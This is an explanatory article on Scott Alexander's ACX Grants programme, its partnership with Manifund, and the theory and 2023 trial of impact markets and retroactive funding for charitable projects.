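# ACX Grants and Manifund: the partnership and its impact market

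## ACX Grants, Manifund and how they divide the work

ACX Grants is a small-grants programme for charitable and scientific projects, run by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander through his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He has held three rounds, announcing winners in December 2021, February 2024 and October 2025, and the grants he has listed total about $4.6 million. Manifund has been his partner since the second round. It is a US charity that grew out of Manifold Markets, a company whose website lets people bet on future events. Manifund handles the money and hosts public pages for the projects. The two have also tried to build an impact market, in which investors pay for charitable projects and funders later reward the successful ones.

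Most applicants are readers of the blog. In his first call for applications, in November 2021, Alexander said he would consider people with or without an academic post or a record of past successes. He argued that governments and billionaires already fund the large and obvious opportunities, so someone with less to give might do more good as a charitable "angel investor", backing projects too small and odd for them to notice. In his 2025 call, which was more specific, he asked for "novel ways to change complex systems" through technology, new institutions or targeted political change. He expected most grants to be between $5,000 and $50,000, with a few up to $100,000.

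The money comes partly from Alexander and mostly from richer readers. During the cryptocurrency boom, some readers sent Alexander cryptocurrency, advised him to buy it, or paid him in it for digital collectibles of his posts. Much of it rose in value, and he moved the proceeds into AI stocks, which also rose. He regards the gains as unearned and wants to give some of them back. In 2025 he thought he could afford about five more rounds.

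### How a grantee came to handle the payments

One of the smaller awards in the first round went to James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen, who now help to run the programme. In *ACX Grants Results* (2021), Alexander gave them $20,000 for a prediction market where anyone could post a question and then rule on the answer, with no appeal. He admitted he had no idea how this would turn out. The site became Manifold Markets, and by mid-2025 its users had created more than 150,000 markets.

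Manifold's charity arm began as a side project that let traders donate their winnings to a charity of their choice. In about April 2022 it received $500,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year. Alexander had found choosing grants so miserable that he was looking for a new kind of institution to do it for him. Chen and Rachel Weinberg built the first version of the Manifund site in under two weeks, to run a small trial of an impact market with Alexander in 2023.

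Speed seems to have mattered a lot to Alexander. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), he recalls asking two or three teams for something he needed. The Manifold team had built it and were pestering him to launch a trial before some of the others had replied.

After investors had put money into the 2023 trial, Manifund had little to do for six months while the projects ran. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the FTX Future Fund, suggested filling the gap with regranting, which means giving chosen individuals a budget to award as grants at their own discretion. He found a donor in mid-2023. Manifund also opened its site to anyone who wanted to ask publicly for charitable money. So when Alexander announced his second round at the end of that year, his former grantees already had a working system for collecting and paying out donations. Chen left Manifold in 2024 and stayed with Manifund.

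Alexander needed such a system. His *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* (2022) has a section on the trouble of sending people money. PayPal's fee of 2 to 3 percent takes at least $1,000 out of a $50,000 grant. Banks cap the size of wires, and his own bank sometimes told him that a recipient's account did not exist. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the movement that tries to find where donations do the most good, agreed to make most of the payments in that first round. But as a registered charity it could not pay for political campaigns, so Alexander had to pay some of the activists himself. It also could not let a donor steer its grants, so he could not give to his own programme through it and had to split the funding in two.

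### One grant from form to project page

Applicants fill in an online form, which should take 15 to 30 minutes. An evaluator with questions may email or call, which should take about as long.

Volunteers then read the shortlisted applications in the fields they know. Alexander recruited the first of them by begging friends and professional grantmakers, and his biology panel included a commenter from the blog and a woman he had once met at a party. The five panelists' ratings correlated moderately with one another (0.55), while Alexander's own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. He took this as a sign that their ratings reflected something real. They may have, but people with similar training can also make the same mistakes, and on three proposals one evaluator gave the highest possible rating and another the lowest. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander (2025) thanked roughly 100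 volunteers he had never needed to call on.

Alexander chooses which projects to fund. A rejection is often weak evidence of a project's quality, because he may have lacked the money or found no one able to judge the work. He forwards some applications to foundations and venture capitalists that might suit them better. In 2024 he also offered unfunded applicants a place on Manifund's impact market.

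While Alexander is deciding, donors can add to his budget. They can give through Manifund's *ACX Grants fund* page by credit card, bank transfer, donor-advised fund (a charitable account that donors pay into first and direct later) or existing Manifund balance. Larger donors often deal with Alexander directly. Money that arrives after the awards goes towards the next round.

Manifund then pays the winners, usually by bank wire. In 2025 Alexander aimed to choose them by October 1 and have them paid by November 1. Much of the routine is now automatic. *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust*, a 2026 Manifund post on what a grant programme needs, mentions digital grant agreements and a payment system that lets grantees collect the money themselves. Every few years Alexander may send grantees another short form asking how the project went.

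When Alexander announced the 2024 winners, he sent readers to Manifund to see which projects wanted more money, donate to them and argue about the proposals in the comments. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* (2024) page offers the same option for some of the directly funded projects. These are ordinary donations, so the donor gets no share in the project and no claim on any later prize.

Top-ups let a good project grow beyond what Alexander could afford, but the donors who provide them also rely on his judgement, which has worried him. During the first round, some applicants wanted a token sum from him so that they could tell richer funders he supported them. If every grantmaker relies on the last one, he wrote, a single poor decision can move far more money than the person who made it intended. A public page showing his approval encourages the same reliance, although readers can at least study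 the proposal and question the applicant before they give.

In *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* (2025), Alexander reports that several grantees found the recognition more helpful than the money. He suggests that applicants who want only the recognition ask for a $1 grant, but warns that this might be harder to get than $5,000, because his approval would be worthless if he gave it to everyone who asked.

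### Who bears the cost

ACX Grants can report no overhead because its evaluators volunteer, Alexander does the coordinating himself, and Manifund's staff manage the funds, payments, website and any programming the round requires. Alexander's coordinating involves sending "a zillion emails", according to the Manifund post. Manifund tells donors that their deposits go straight to ACX Grants.

The work still costs money. Manifund's regranting programme, which asks donors to contribute 5 percent to Manifund's operating budget, gives a rough idea of how much. The same rate on the grants Alexander listed in 2025 would come to about $82,000. It is hard to know whether 5 percent covers the real cost of a round, but a donor who compares ACX Grants with a foundation that pays its own staff should include an estimate like this in the cost of ACX Grants.

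The division between Alexander choosing the grants and Manifund paying them is also not strict. Chen led Manifund's work on the 2025 round and also served as an evaluator, both for forecasting projects and as a generalist. He and James Grugett are also listed as donors on Manifund's *ACX Grants* page. One person can therefore help judge an application, contribute to the fund and run the organisation that pays the winner. This is hard to avoid in so small a circle, and Alexander still makes the final decision. Two of the 2025 evaluators, Misha Gurevich and Nuño Sempere, won $50,000 grants for their own projects, and in both cases Alexander brought in an outside funder because of the conflict of interest.

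### The three rounds compared

| | First round (2021) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 656 | not given in the results | 654 |
| Grants | 38 | 33 listed | 42, of which 39 listed |
| Total of listed grants | $1.65 million | $1.31 million | $1.65 million |
| Median listed grant | $40,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Alexander's own pledge | $250,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Main handler of payments | Centre for Effective Altruism | Manifund | Manifund |

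About 6 percent of applicants won an award in the first and third rounds. Alexander left some grants off the 2025 list, mostly because the recipients want to keep their projects secret for now, so the total for that year is probably higher than the table shows. One winner from the first round and one from the second returned the money.

Each time, outside donors made the round much larger than Alexander could count on beforehand. In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, he expected to have $320,000, including $70,000 in nonbinding promises from other people, and to make 10 to 15 grants. He made more than twice as many, with four times the money. In 2025 he hoped for about $1 million and listed grants worth $1.65 million. Some grants have also exceeded the stated range: nine of the 39 on the 2025 list are above $50,000, and the largest, for air purifiers in schools, is $150,000.

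According to Manifund's post, Alexander's share of the money is about a quarter. His three announced pledges add up to $700,000, or about 15 percent of the listed grants, which suggests a smaller share unless he gave more than he had promised. Either way, the programme depends mainly on a small group of wealthy readers who trust his judgement, and a round could shrink quickly if they lost interest.

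### SAFEs and convertible grants

Some of those readers' money has helped start valuable companies, but ACX Grants owns no part of them. In 2025 Alexander proposed funding start-ups partly through a SAFE, a contract that gives the funder a claim on shares the company issues later. Other projects would get a convertible grant, an ordinary grant with a signed promise that ACX Grants will receive an equity claim if the project becomes a start-up. The programme, not Alexander, would own the claims, and any profits would pay for future rounds.

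In mid-2025 he put the combined value of start-ups from the first two rounds at very roughly $50 million. A funder who backs a company at the very beginning usually gets about 5 percent, so by his estimate the programme had missed out on shares worth $2.5 million on paper. Those shares would have covered most of the roughly $3 million the two rounds cost, even though only about a fifth of the grantees were trying to build that kind of company.

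The sum is a value on paper. Much of it is in one company, the valuations were old, and Manifold, which investors had once valued at $22 million, was struggling to find revenue. Alexander treats the sum only as a sanity check. Shares in a young private company are hard to sell, so a fund that held them might still have had no cash for the next round.

He had other doubts about companies. Venture capitalists already fund them, and if they turn a company down, perhaps a blogger should hesitate too. He answered that some companies may not be worth funding for profit alone but still deserve money once their charitable effects are counted. That left the question of whether to give or invest. Investing would require a more formal organisation, some of a venture capitalist's skills, and a plan for the shares in case ACX Grants closed. Manifund would have to do most of the legal work. A programme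 that owned part of one company might also hesitate to help its competitor.

Alexander had himself pointed out another difficulty with convertible grants. Shortly before the 2025 call, he wrote that there was no real way to sign a contract for equity in a company that does not exist yet, and that he disliked informal promises that people could get rich by breaking. The call then proposed a signed agreement of roughly this kind, with the details still to be settled. But grantees could opt out for any good reason, including that the paperwork made them nervous, and Alexander promised to keep choosing projects for their charitable value.

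It is unclear how far the plan got. The October 2025 results mention neither SAFEs nor convertible grants and describe every award simply as a grant.

### Manifund and ACX Grants in 2026

Manifund now does much more than pay out Alexander's grants. Its regranting programme, which now concentrates on AI safety, has had a total budget of $5.2 million since 2023. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million of that in 2025, more than the total of that year's listed ACX Grants. Manifund aimed to raise $2 million to $5 million for 2026, and $5 million would fund about 35 regrantors. Manifund says a regrantor can support individuals and companies as well as charities, as long as the grant fits its charitable mission. One person controls each budget, whereas a foundation might use a committee, and this is supposed to get money to projects weeks or months sooner.

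Besides regranting, Manifund maintains an open site where people can publicly request funding, and it supports other people's grant programmes. It also has a festival series, a community space and a software incubator.

ACX Grants is between rounds. In October 2025 Alexander expected the next round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027, and no call for applications seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

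## The argument for paying for charity after it succeeds

Alexander's case for an impact market starts from how hard he found it to choose grants. A person running a small programme has to decide which diseases to fight and how, usually without being an epidemiologist, and a wrong guess wastes the donors' money. It would be easier to pay for projects after they had worked, but most need money to start. An impact market is meant to get that money from investors.

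### Christiano's certificates and Buterin's oracle

The idea is older than ACX Grants. In *Certificates of impact*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2014) suggested that anyone who does something good could issue and sell a certificate for it. Buyers would treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed themselves, so they would pay up to what they would have spent to make it happen. One person may be able to do a project, while another wants to fund it and a third knows whether it is any good. Christiano thought prices could help them cooperate, as they do in ordinary business. In one of his examples, investors finance a malaria vaccine and, if it works, sell their certificates to a philanthropist.

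Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published a related proposal with several co-authors in July 2021. His principle was that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful." According to the EA Forum's *Certificate of impact* page, the proposal called for an organisation named the Results Oracle, which would judge finished projects and reward the good ones. It could pay the people responsible or promise to buy a token linked to the project at a minimum price. If people can trade the token early, its price becomes a forecast of the reward.

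Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, tried the judging part that October. Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) reports that 22 voters divided $1 million among 58 projects for work already done.

Alexander set out his own version in the July 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Impact Markets*. He compares it to venture capital for charity. A project sells impact certificates, which are shares in the credit for whatever good it does. Investors buy them hoping to resell them to what he calls a "final oracular funder", or more plainly, a retroactive funder.

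### One malaria project, then many

In Alexander's first example, he has a plan to end malaria in Senegal. It will cost $1 million and, if it works, be worth $5 million to the Senegalese. Foundations do not see its merit, so he sells all the certificates to investors with biotech experience for $1 million. The plan works, and the foundations can now see that it did, so they pay the investors $5 million. Anyone who gave the plan more than a one in five chance of working would have expected to make money by investing.

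The argument assumes that success is easier to recognise than to predict. Alexander's examples are an obvious success, penicillin, and an obvious failure, flying cars, but most charitable projects are less clear. After its third round, which had more than 600 projects, Optimism concluded that it lacked comparable measures of impact and that the range of projects had overwhelmed its voters. OSO's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, written in late 2024 by a team that helped Optimism assess its rounds, found that people were good at saying which project was more valuable but bad at saying how much more, which an investor needs to know. In the fifth round, experts and non-experts made quite different choices about finished work, and most of the voters surveyed preferred the experts' choices once they had seen both. A retroactive funder therefore still needs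 to know the subject, even though waiting helps.

Investors also have a reason to be careful, because they risk their own money and the retroactive funder pays nothing for failures. The better they choose, the more they have to invest next time. Alexander expected the first investors to be fairly ordinary people, such as software engineers, and thought that some of them probably had a hidden talent for picking charities.

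His second example shows what such a talent would be worth. Suppose an unlimited number of malaria charities each want $1 million. A quarter of them will succeed and produce $5 million in benefits, and the rest will produce nothing. A retroactive funder who cannot tell them apart must spend an average of $4 million on direct grants to get one success. An investor who picks winners half the time needs to spend only $2 million. Any price between $2 million and $4 million for a successful project's certificates leaves both better off. At $3 million, the investor makes $1 million per success and the funder saves $1 million.

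More generally, the lowest workable price is the cost of a project divided by the investor's success rate, and the highest is the cost divided by the funder's. If the investor is no better than the funder, the two prices are equal and there is no gain to share. Even a good investor would want more than the minimum, since two projects that each have a 50 percent chance of success will both fail a quarter of the time. The funder should refuse to pay the $5 million that the foundations paid in the first example, because it can buy the same benefit for $4 million with direct grants.

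### Shares, pledges and prize money

Alexander thought that offering prizes for good work, without involving investors, would mostly encourage cheap things that people might have done anyway, because nobody would get money in advance. Selling a $1 million project as a single certificate could raise money only from someone who had the full amount. He preferred to split the certificate into, say, 10,000 shares at $100 each. If a retroactive funder later valued the project at $5 million, investors would receive $500 per share.

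Splitting the certificate creates a new risk. Suppose the malaria charity needs $500,000 to build a medicine factory and another $500,000 to make the medicine. If investors buy only $400,000 of shares, the charity cannot finish the factory, and the investors lose their money. Investors who fear this may not buy at all. Alexander's solution is an assurance contract, in which pledges bind only if their total reaches the target. Alice pledges $400,000 and Bob pledges $300,000, but neither owes anything until Carol pledges the last $300,000. Kickstarter campaigns work the same way.

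The target can be hard to choose. The same charity might say it could cure malaria across West Africa with $10 million. An investor who believes only in the Senegal plan puts in $1 million, and less careful investors add $9 million for the expansion. As she expected, Senegal produces $5 million in benefits and the expansion produces nothing. But she owns only a tenth of the shares, so she gets $500,000 back and loses half her money. Separate shares for the expansion would protect her but make the market more complicated.

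Investors also have to guess how much retroactive funding there will be. Alexander originally planned to promise a fixed sum, for example $1 million, and award it a year later. If investors put in $1 million altogether, they break even on average. But if others then add $9 million, the total investment is $10 million for only $1 million in prizes, and the average investor gets back ten cents on the dollar. An early investor cannot foresee this added investment, which is unrelated to the quality of her project.

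The organiser could cap total investment at the amount of the prize money. That would prevent the crowding, but someone with average judgement would still have no financial reason to take part. And if most of the projects did very well, the fixed sum would be less than they were worth, so investors who expected this would put in too little.

Alexander leaned towards very large buyers, such as the foundation Open Philanthropy or the FTX Future Fund, that could promise to pay for every project that deserved it. But investors would then depend on one organisation's tastes. A new chief executive might fund only two-thirds as many projects, or the foundation might give up on tropical diseases just after someone had invested in a malaria cure. Many such buyers would be safer, but he saw this more as the end state of a successful market than as a way to start one. The danger was greater than his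 examples suggest, since the Future Fund was gone four months after he wrote.

Even a reliable buyer might pay unpredictable prices. For a project with a 50 percent chance of success, it matters a great deal whether the reward will be $500,000 or $5 million. A published rate, such as $1,000 for each life saved, would solve this problem for projects whose results are easy to count. It works badly for lobbying to prevent future pandemics, where success means that nothing happens. It also invites cheating. If a funder pays $500 for each person educated about rationality, the founder has an incentive to teach each one as little as possible. One of Alexander's reviewers suggested that funders go through a list of past grants, such as Alexander's from 2021, and publish what they would have paid for each.

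He also considered one of Buterin's ideas for how the funder could buy the certificates. The funder announces a valuation, meaning a price for all the certificates together, and buys any share offered at that valuation. This gives a funder with few competitors less room to play investors off against one another.

### Who gets the surplus

These arrangements make sense when people disagree about which projects will work. When everyone agrees, investors may collect the profit without contributing any judgement. Suppose everyone knows that a $1 million project will produce $5 million in benefits. If the charity sells its shares for $100 each, the fastest buyers will take them all and resell them for as much as $499.

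An auction would give more of that money to the charity. Manifund later adopted one, and its *Impact certificates* page gives the example of a project that needs at least $5,000. Investors bid $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000, $3,000 at $8,000, $2,000 at $6,000 and $3,000 at $5,000. Manifund accepts bids from the highest valuation down until they cover all the shares for sale. The first three bids succeed, all three investors buy at the $6,000 valuation, and the project gets $1,000 more than its minimum.

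Founders could get rich if their project raises more than it costs, or if they keep some of the shares. If the founder of the Senegal project sells half the certificates for the $1 million he needs, and a funder later buys all of them for $5 million, he and his investors each get $2.5 million. Alexander was "extremely split" about this. The prospect of getting rich might attract brilliant people who would otherwise go into business. But if founders generally kept half the shares, funders would have to pay about twice as much for the same projects, and some of the donations would end up paying for founders' luxuries. One of his reviewers mentioned an AI safety researcher who earned an ordinary six-figure engineer's salary for work that big foundations might value at $10 million a year. A successful impact market might raise that person's pay more than tenfold for the same work.

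Christiano had described a similar problem in 2014. People who could do some good very cheaply would still sell their certificates at the going price, and funders might pay for things that would have happened anyway. He guessed that many cheap opportunities were unused, and that using them mattered more than who ended up with the money.

Alexander sketched a compromise in which investors compete by accepting fewer shares. If one offers the full $1 million for 25 percent of the certificates and another offers the same amount for 21 percent, the second wins. When the retroactive funder values the project at $5 million, that investor receives $1.05 million. The founder keeps the other 79 percent as a mark of credit but cannot sell it, so most of the surplus stays with the funder. The compromise requires retroactive funders to agree never to buy founders' shares. It also gives founders little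 reason to hold out for the best offer, although Alexander suggested paying them a small bonus for the shares they keep. He said he hated all the options he had come up with.

Some reviewers who might become retroactive funders proposed the simpler answer of paying less. When everyone already knows a project is good, they could even skip the market and make a direct grant of $1 million, with no investor to reward. An impact market is more useful for projects that a funder would probably have rejected or never heard of.

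High rewards would also give investors a reason to lobby. An investor who could make millions of dollars from a foundation's decisions will want influence over it, much as defence contractors cultivate the US military without openly bribing anyone. Alexander had trouble imagining this at Open Philanthropy or the Future Fund as they were then, but he worried about the pressure over many years. Losses could distort decisions too, because most investors in a risky project should expect to lose everything, and a funder may be tempted to rescue the ones who seem most pitiful. He suggested a norm that nobody should invest more than they can afford to lose.

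### Projects that are harmful on average

Suppose the malaria cure has a 25 percent chance of giving everyone cancer, which would do $100 million in harm. Alexander calculates the project's expected value as $5 million minus a quarter of $100 million, or minus $20 million. (If the cure provides the $5 million benefit only when it doesn't cause cancer, the result is minus $21.25 million.) A normal charity would refuse to fund the project. But an investor who cares only about money has a 75 percent chance of receiving $5 million and otherwise receives nothing, so a $1 million stake returns $3.75 million on average.

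Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) had made this objection at length in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* a month earlier. The certificates of a disastrous project end up worth nothing, the same as those of a useless one, so they can trade at a high price even if everyone believes the project will do more harm than good. Short selling would not bring the price down. If there is a 10 percent chance the certificates will end up worth $1 million, they are worth $100,000 today, and anyone who sells them short for less will lose money on average. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worried most about fields such as virology and AI, where one mistake could be catastrophic.

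Denis Drescher and his colleagues, who were building another impact market, proposed a remedy. A retroactive funder would estimate how much good a project did and how much good it had seemed likely to do before it began, then pay according to the lower figure. The dangerous malaria cure would earn nothing even if it worked, and investors who knew the rule would stay away. But the funder would then have to make predictions again, which the market was meant to make unnecessary. Alexander accepted that this weakened the case, but thought it was probably easier to notice a possible harm than to predict whether a project would work.

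Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubted that funders would follow the rule. After a risky project has turned out well, hindsight makes it look safer than it was. Some funders will also prefer the simpler rule of paying for whatever they like. Investors need only one such buyer, so careful funders cannot bring the price down by declining to buy.

Some commenters replied that ordinary investors can also profit from harmful businesses without paying for the damage. One answer was that a harmful business usually has to keep operating to do more damage, and people can sue it in the meantime, whereas a dangerous experiment may need to happen only once. Drescher's team compared their market to prize contests, which they said have the same flaw but do not routinely cause catastrophes. The team could also remove any certificate from their site or shut the site down.

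Other commenters wanted projects to put up a deposit, which they would lose if they did harm, or to buy insurance against the harm. Insurance would work well with Alexander's numbers, because an insurer would charge at least $25 million to cover a 25 percent chance of a $100 million loss, and nobody would pay that to earn $3.75 million. But the insurer has to be able to pay for the loss, and no insurer could cover the cost of a global pandemic. Projects might also move to a rival market that did not require insurance.

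The objection seems strong enough to justify excluding dangerous biology and similar work from an impact market. It is much weaker for small projects whose worst likely result is wasted money, and an organiser who reviews every proposal can limit the market to such projects.

### The legal advice in 2022

Alexander consulted a lawyer, who said that impact certificates are unregistered securities. In the United States, people can legally sell these to accredited investors, whom Alexander described as roughly those earning more than $200,000 a year. A market that checked buyers' incomes could probably operate there, but it would exclude most of the ordinary people whose judgement might be useful.

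The lawyer also said that buying a certificate would never be tax-deductible. An investor therefore gives up a tax benefit that a donor would get, and needs a larger expected profit to make up for it. Alexander knew of no precedent for a charity spending large sums to buy out private investors, so it was unclear whether one could. When Manifund built its market, it let investors use their profits only for donations, for legal reasons, which weakens the financial incentive that much of the argument relies on.

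### What only a trial could show

The theory does not establish whether investors choose projects better than funders do, or by how much. In Alexander's example, the investor is right twice as often as the funder, which leaves $2 million per success for them to share. If the investor were right 30 percent of the time and the funder 25 percent, she would spend about $3.3 million per success. The remaining $0.7 million would have to pay for her time and risk and for the funder's work in judging the results.

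If a funder already knew who the best investors were, it could give them regranting budgets and avoid paying them a profit. An impact market would be more useful for finding out who they are. That could take many projects, since someone who picks three winners in a row may only have been lucky.

After five rounds of retroactive funding by Optimism, OSO still had no data showing that this approach led to better results than other ways of giving money. Even better data from those rounds would be of little help in judging whether investors choose well, because the rounds rewarded finished work and did not ask investors to choose among proposals. Testing that would require letting people invest before the work began and then comparing their choices with a grantmaker's.

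## Small trials with prize money promised in advance

In early 2023, Alexander and the Manifold team ran a small impact market for forecasting projects, called the Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants. Chen recalls in *What happened to impact markets* (2026) that they chose forecasting because Alexander, and perhaps Manifold, could act as retroactive funders in that field.

### The rules in 2023

Alexander set out the terms in *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* (2023) and put up $20,000 of his own money. An anonymous donor then offered another $20,000, but Alexander said in *Impact market mini grants update* (2023) that he would take it only if he found enough good projects to spend it on. Investors therefore knew only that the prize money would be between $20,000 and $40,000. Only accredited investors could take part. If the government stopped the trial, Alexander would refund up to the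 first $20,000.

Founders posted their proposals on Manifund. They could sell all their certificates or keep some, and those who did not care about impact markets could treat the process as an ordinary grant application. Investors bid for shares in auctions that closed in March, and 18 projects raised enough to go ahead. Their founders then had until September 1 to do as much of the work as they could.

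Five judges put a dollar value on each project: Alexander, Chen, Nathan Young, Marcus Abramovitch and the pseudonymous Drethelin. Alexander had not yet chosen the judges when investors were bidding. He offered to buy each project's certificates at the median of the five valuations. He had originally planned to divide a fixed sum in proportion to the valuations, but then one excellent project would have lowered the price of all the others.

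### Who made money

Alexander reported the results on Astral Codex Ten in October 2023. Investors had spent $33,220. The judges' median values added up to $21,125, and only one project was worth more than its investors had paid. Alexander and Chen then decided to overpay for two projects they especially liked. This raised the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

| Project | Investors paid | Final valuation | Investors' part of the final price |
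|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland course | $300 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament | $3,901 | $9,200 | $7,176 |
| Manifolio, a betting calculator | $4,000 | $9,200 | $6,900 |
| Forecasts of long-run results of experiments | $3,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Subsidy for markets on Polymarket | $8,000 | $600 | $600 at most |

Founders who had kept shares received part of the payout. The founders of OPTIC and Manifolio were due $4,324 between them, which leaves at most about $26,800 for the investors, or 81 cents per dollar invested. Alexander compared the $33,220 invested with the full payout of $31,125, which makes the investors' results look better than they were.

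The 13 projects missing from the table had raised about $14,000, and the judges valued them at about $2,600 altogether. Some had produced very little. One founder, who had raised $540, admitted in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that none of the promised code, data or papers had come out.

Still, an average loss is weak evidence that the investors had poor judgement. They put $33,220 into a market that might pay out only $20,000, which is the crowding problem Alexander described in 2022. Some were also happy to lose a little. One investor, whose $2,000 became $1,489, thought of the investment partly as charity and gave the trial 9 out of 10.

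### The three profitable projects

Max Morawski wanted to run workshops on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, where he taught. Benjamin Cosman bought all the certificates for $300. Morawski expected about ten students, but by the autumn he had two classes of about thirty. Cosman got 25 times his money back. Morawski was due nothing because he had sold every share. He reported on Manifund's *Provide rationality EA education at University of Maryland* page that he had spent about $1,000 on the first semester, mostly his own money, and Alexander invited him to ask for some of it back.

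The judges knew the number of students but had to guess the value of teaching them. Alexander supposed that the classes would run for three years and that 5 percent of the students, or about nine people, would become committed to the movement, including about four who would not have found it otherwise. If one of those four pledged a tenth of their income to charity and another went into useful work, each might do $100,000 worth of good, which would make the course worth at least $100,000. Alexander distrusted this kind of calculation, which makes teaching people about the movement look far better than anything else. He also lowered his estimate because the course had little to do with forecasting.

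Chen, the dissenting judge, thought the course fell outside the round's scope. Some readers were uneasy that a panel from this community had given its best result to a project that recruits for the community. Alexander replied that he at least knew sixty people had attended, which nobody could have known in March. That is an advantage over a direct grant, but most of the $7,500 still depended on what the students would do years later.

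OPTIC was a forecasting tournament for college students in Boston. In their proposal, its organisers predicted 30 to 120 competitors, most likely 40 to 60. Only 31 came, but the team and its plans for three more tournaments impressed the judges. Domenic Denicola, the largest investor, invested $3,306 and received $6,072. Saul Munn, one of the three founders, earned $2,024 from the 22 percent of shares he had kept. According to OPTIC's *ACX Forecasting Mini-Grants Update*, about a third of the tournament's money came from a $2,100 grant by the Long-Term Future Fund, so the shareholders were paid for results that a direct grant had helped to produce.

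Denicola wrote that he normally gives almost nothing to charity and that the chance to back his own judgement had drawn him in. He also found a speaker for the tournament, a colleague at Google. One of his main criteria for choosing projects was whether Alexander would like them.

Manifolio tells users of Manifold how much to bet. It uses the Kelly formula, which sets the fraction of your money to stake so that it grows fastest in the long run without your going broke. William Howard built it for about $50 in costs, and investors paid $4,000 for 75 percent of it. In *A tool for making well sized Kelly optimal bets on Manifold*, Howard reported that the site had 465 visits in its first three weeks, but that only 16 people besides him had placed bets through it. He was due $2,300 for the shares he had kept.

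Chen invested in Manifolio and was one of its judges. He also helped decide to pay more than the median price, at which its investors would have lost money. His company stood to benefit too, since Manifolio was a tool for its users. Alexander chose not to worry, because this was a trial and Chen was still giving away more than he received. Letting one person hold all these roles would be hard to justify with larger sums at stake.

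### The Polymarket subsidy and the Base Rate Times

Ezra Brodey's *Subsidize Real Money Prediction Markets on High Impact Topics* raised the most money. Brodey wanted $8,000 to encourage trading on subjects such as nuclear proliferation and AI on Polymarket, a site where people bet real money. He argued that real money attracts better forecasters and gives them a reason to do research. The judges found nothing wrong with the work, but they valued it at $600 because Polymarket already had plenty of markets and they thought they already knew how real-money forecasts compare with play-money ones.

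Alexander took this as a sign that investors had bought something the funder did not want. Chen pointed out that $7,400 of the money came from a member of the founder's family, who was hardly an independent investor. The other investors paid about $25,800 and may have roughly broken even, but only because of the extra money for OPTIC and Manifolio.

A reader suggested that the judges could have prevented the waste by publishing a short first impression of every proposal before the auctions. Alexander answered that writing comments on the 500 or so applications in a full ACX Grants round would take longer than judging them the usual way, and the market was supposed to save grantmakers' time. Another suggestion was to let investors or founders pay for an early opinion, so that judges would write only opinions that somebody wanted.

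The Base Rate Times presents forecasts from prediction markets in the style of a newspaper. Its founder, Marcel van Diemen, valued it at $20,000 and found no investors, but he launched it anyway, as he had said he would. Alexander and his fellow judges later valued it at $6,000. At the median prices, that would have made it the second most successful project in the round. But it had never entered the market, so van Diemen received no prize. His Manifund account shows that he later withdrew $4,275, nearly all of it from ordinary donations.

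The investors were right to refuse, because anyone who bought at a $20,000 valuation would have lost 70 percent. Requiring founders to name a price caused the problem. Van Diemen asked for too much, and Morawski asked for so little that his investor got the entire reward. In an ordinary grants round, both could have asked for the cost of the work. One reader proposed that every founder sell 75 percent of the certificates and let the auction set the price, and Manifund was interested in trying something similar.

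### Judging an unfinished project

Devansh Mehta was building his own impact market, for investigative journalism in India, with certificates recorded on a blockchain. The market was far from finished in September, and the judges' median valuation of it was $1,000. Four of the judges gave it fairly low values, but Abramovitch, who was on the panel because he was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, thought it was worth $50,000.

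An average would have been at least $10,000, because Abramovitch's valuation alone contributes that much. The median is the same whether the highest valuation is $2,000 or $50,000. This protects the funder from one judge's mistake, but it also means that a project with a small chance of enormous success will get very little unless at least three of the five judges believe in it.

Abramovitch explained that he saw a 5 to 10 percent chance that the project would be worth more than $1 million, and 5 percent of $1 million is $50,000. Chen had called the $50,000 figure crazy for some mock-ups and a little code, but found it "kinda reasonable" after this explanation. Chen also noticed that it was a bet on the future, which retroactive funding was meant to avoid.

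The rules were partly to blame. Alexander had told investors that only work completed by September 1 would count, but the judges had instructions to consider what a project's current state suggested about its future results. Ignoring future results would have been simpler, but half of a good project may be worth almost nothing if nobody finishes it. Alexander compared the trial to investing in a start-up at the beginning and selling a few years later, when the buyer still has to judge its potential.

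He felt that he had failed Mehta, and offered him and his main investor, Carl Saldanha, a choice. They could take the $1,000 now or wait until the project had gone as far as it would go. If they waited, they would get nothing if it failed and up to $10,000 if it succeeded. Waiting would make financial sense only if they thought the project had more than a 10 percent chance of earning the maximum, or a higher chance of earning a smaller amount.

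Longer trials would leave less to predict, but investors would have to wait longer for their money. Several buyers acting separately would also have changed the results. A reader calculated that nine of the 18 projects would have made a profit if each judge had bought certificates at his own valuation. In eight of those nine, only one or two judges valued the project above the price investors had paid. Investors would have done better, but sometimes by finding the one judge who was too optimistic. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt had feared this would happen with dangerous projects.

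### Alexander's 4 and Chen's 6

Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. The site worked, projects got funded, nobody found a loophole that would cost him a fortune, and no one had complained of being cheated. But he and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices, and the investors had spent more than the results were worth. He also called the market "in many ways fake", because it had one guaranteed buyer with a small budget and everyone was expected to sell after six months.

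Chen gave it a 6. He thought the Polymarket investment had distorted the totals and that admitting only accredited investors had probably kept out people with good judgement. But the results made him think new projects might do better with an organisation like Y Combinator, which selects start-ups carefully and then helps them, than with a competitive market.

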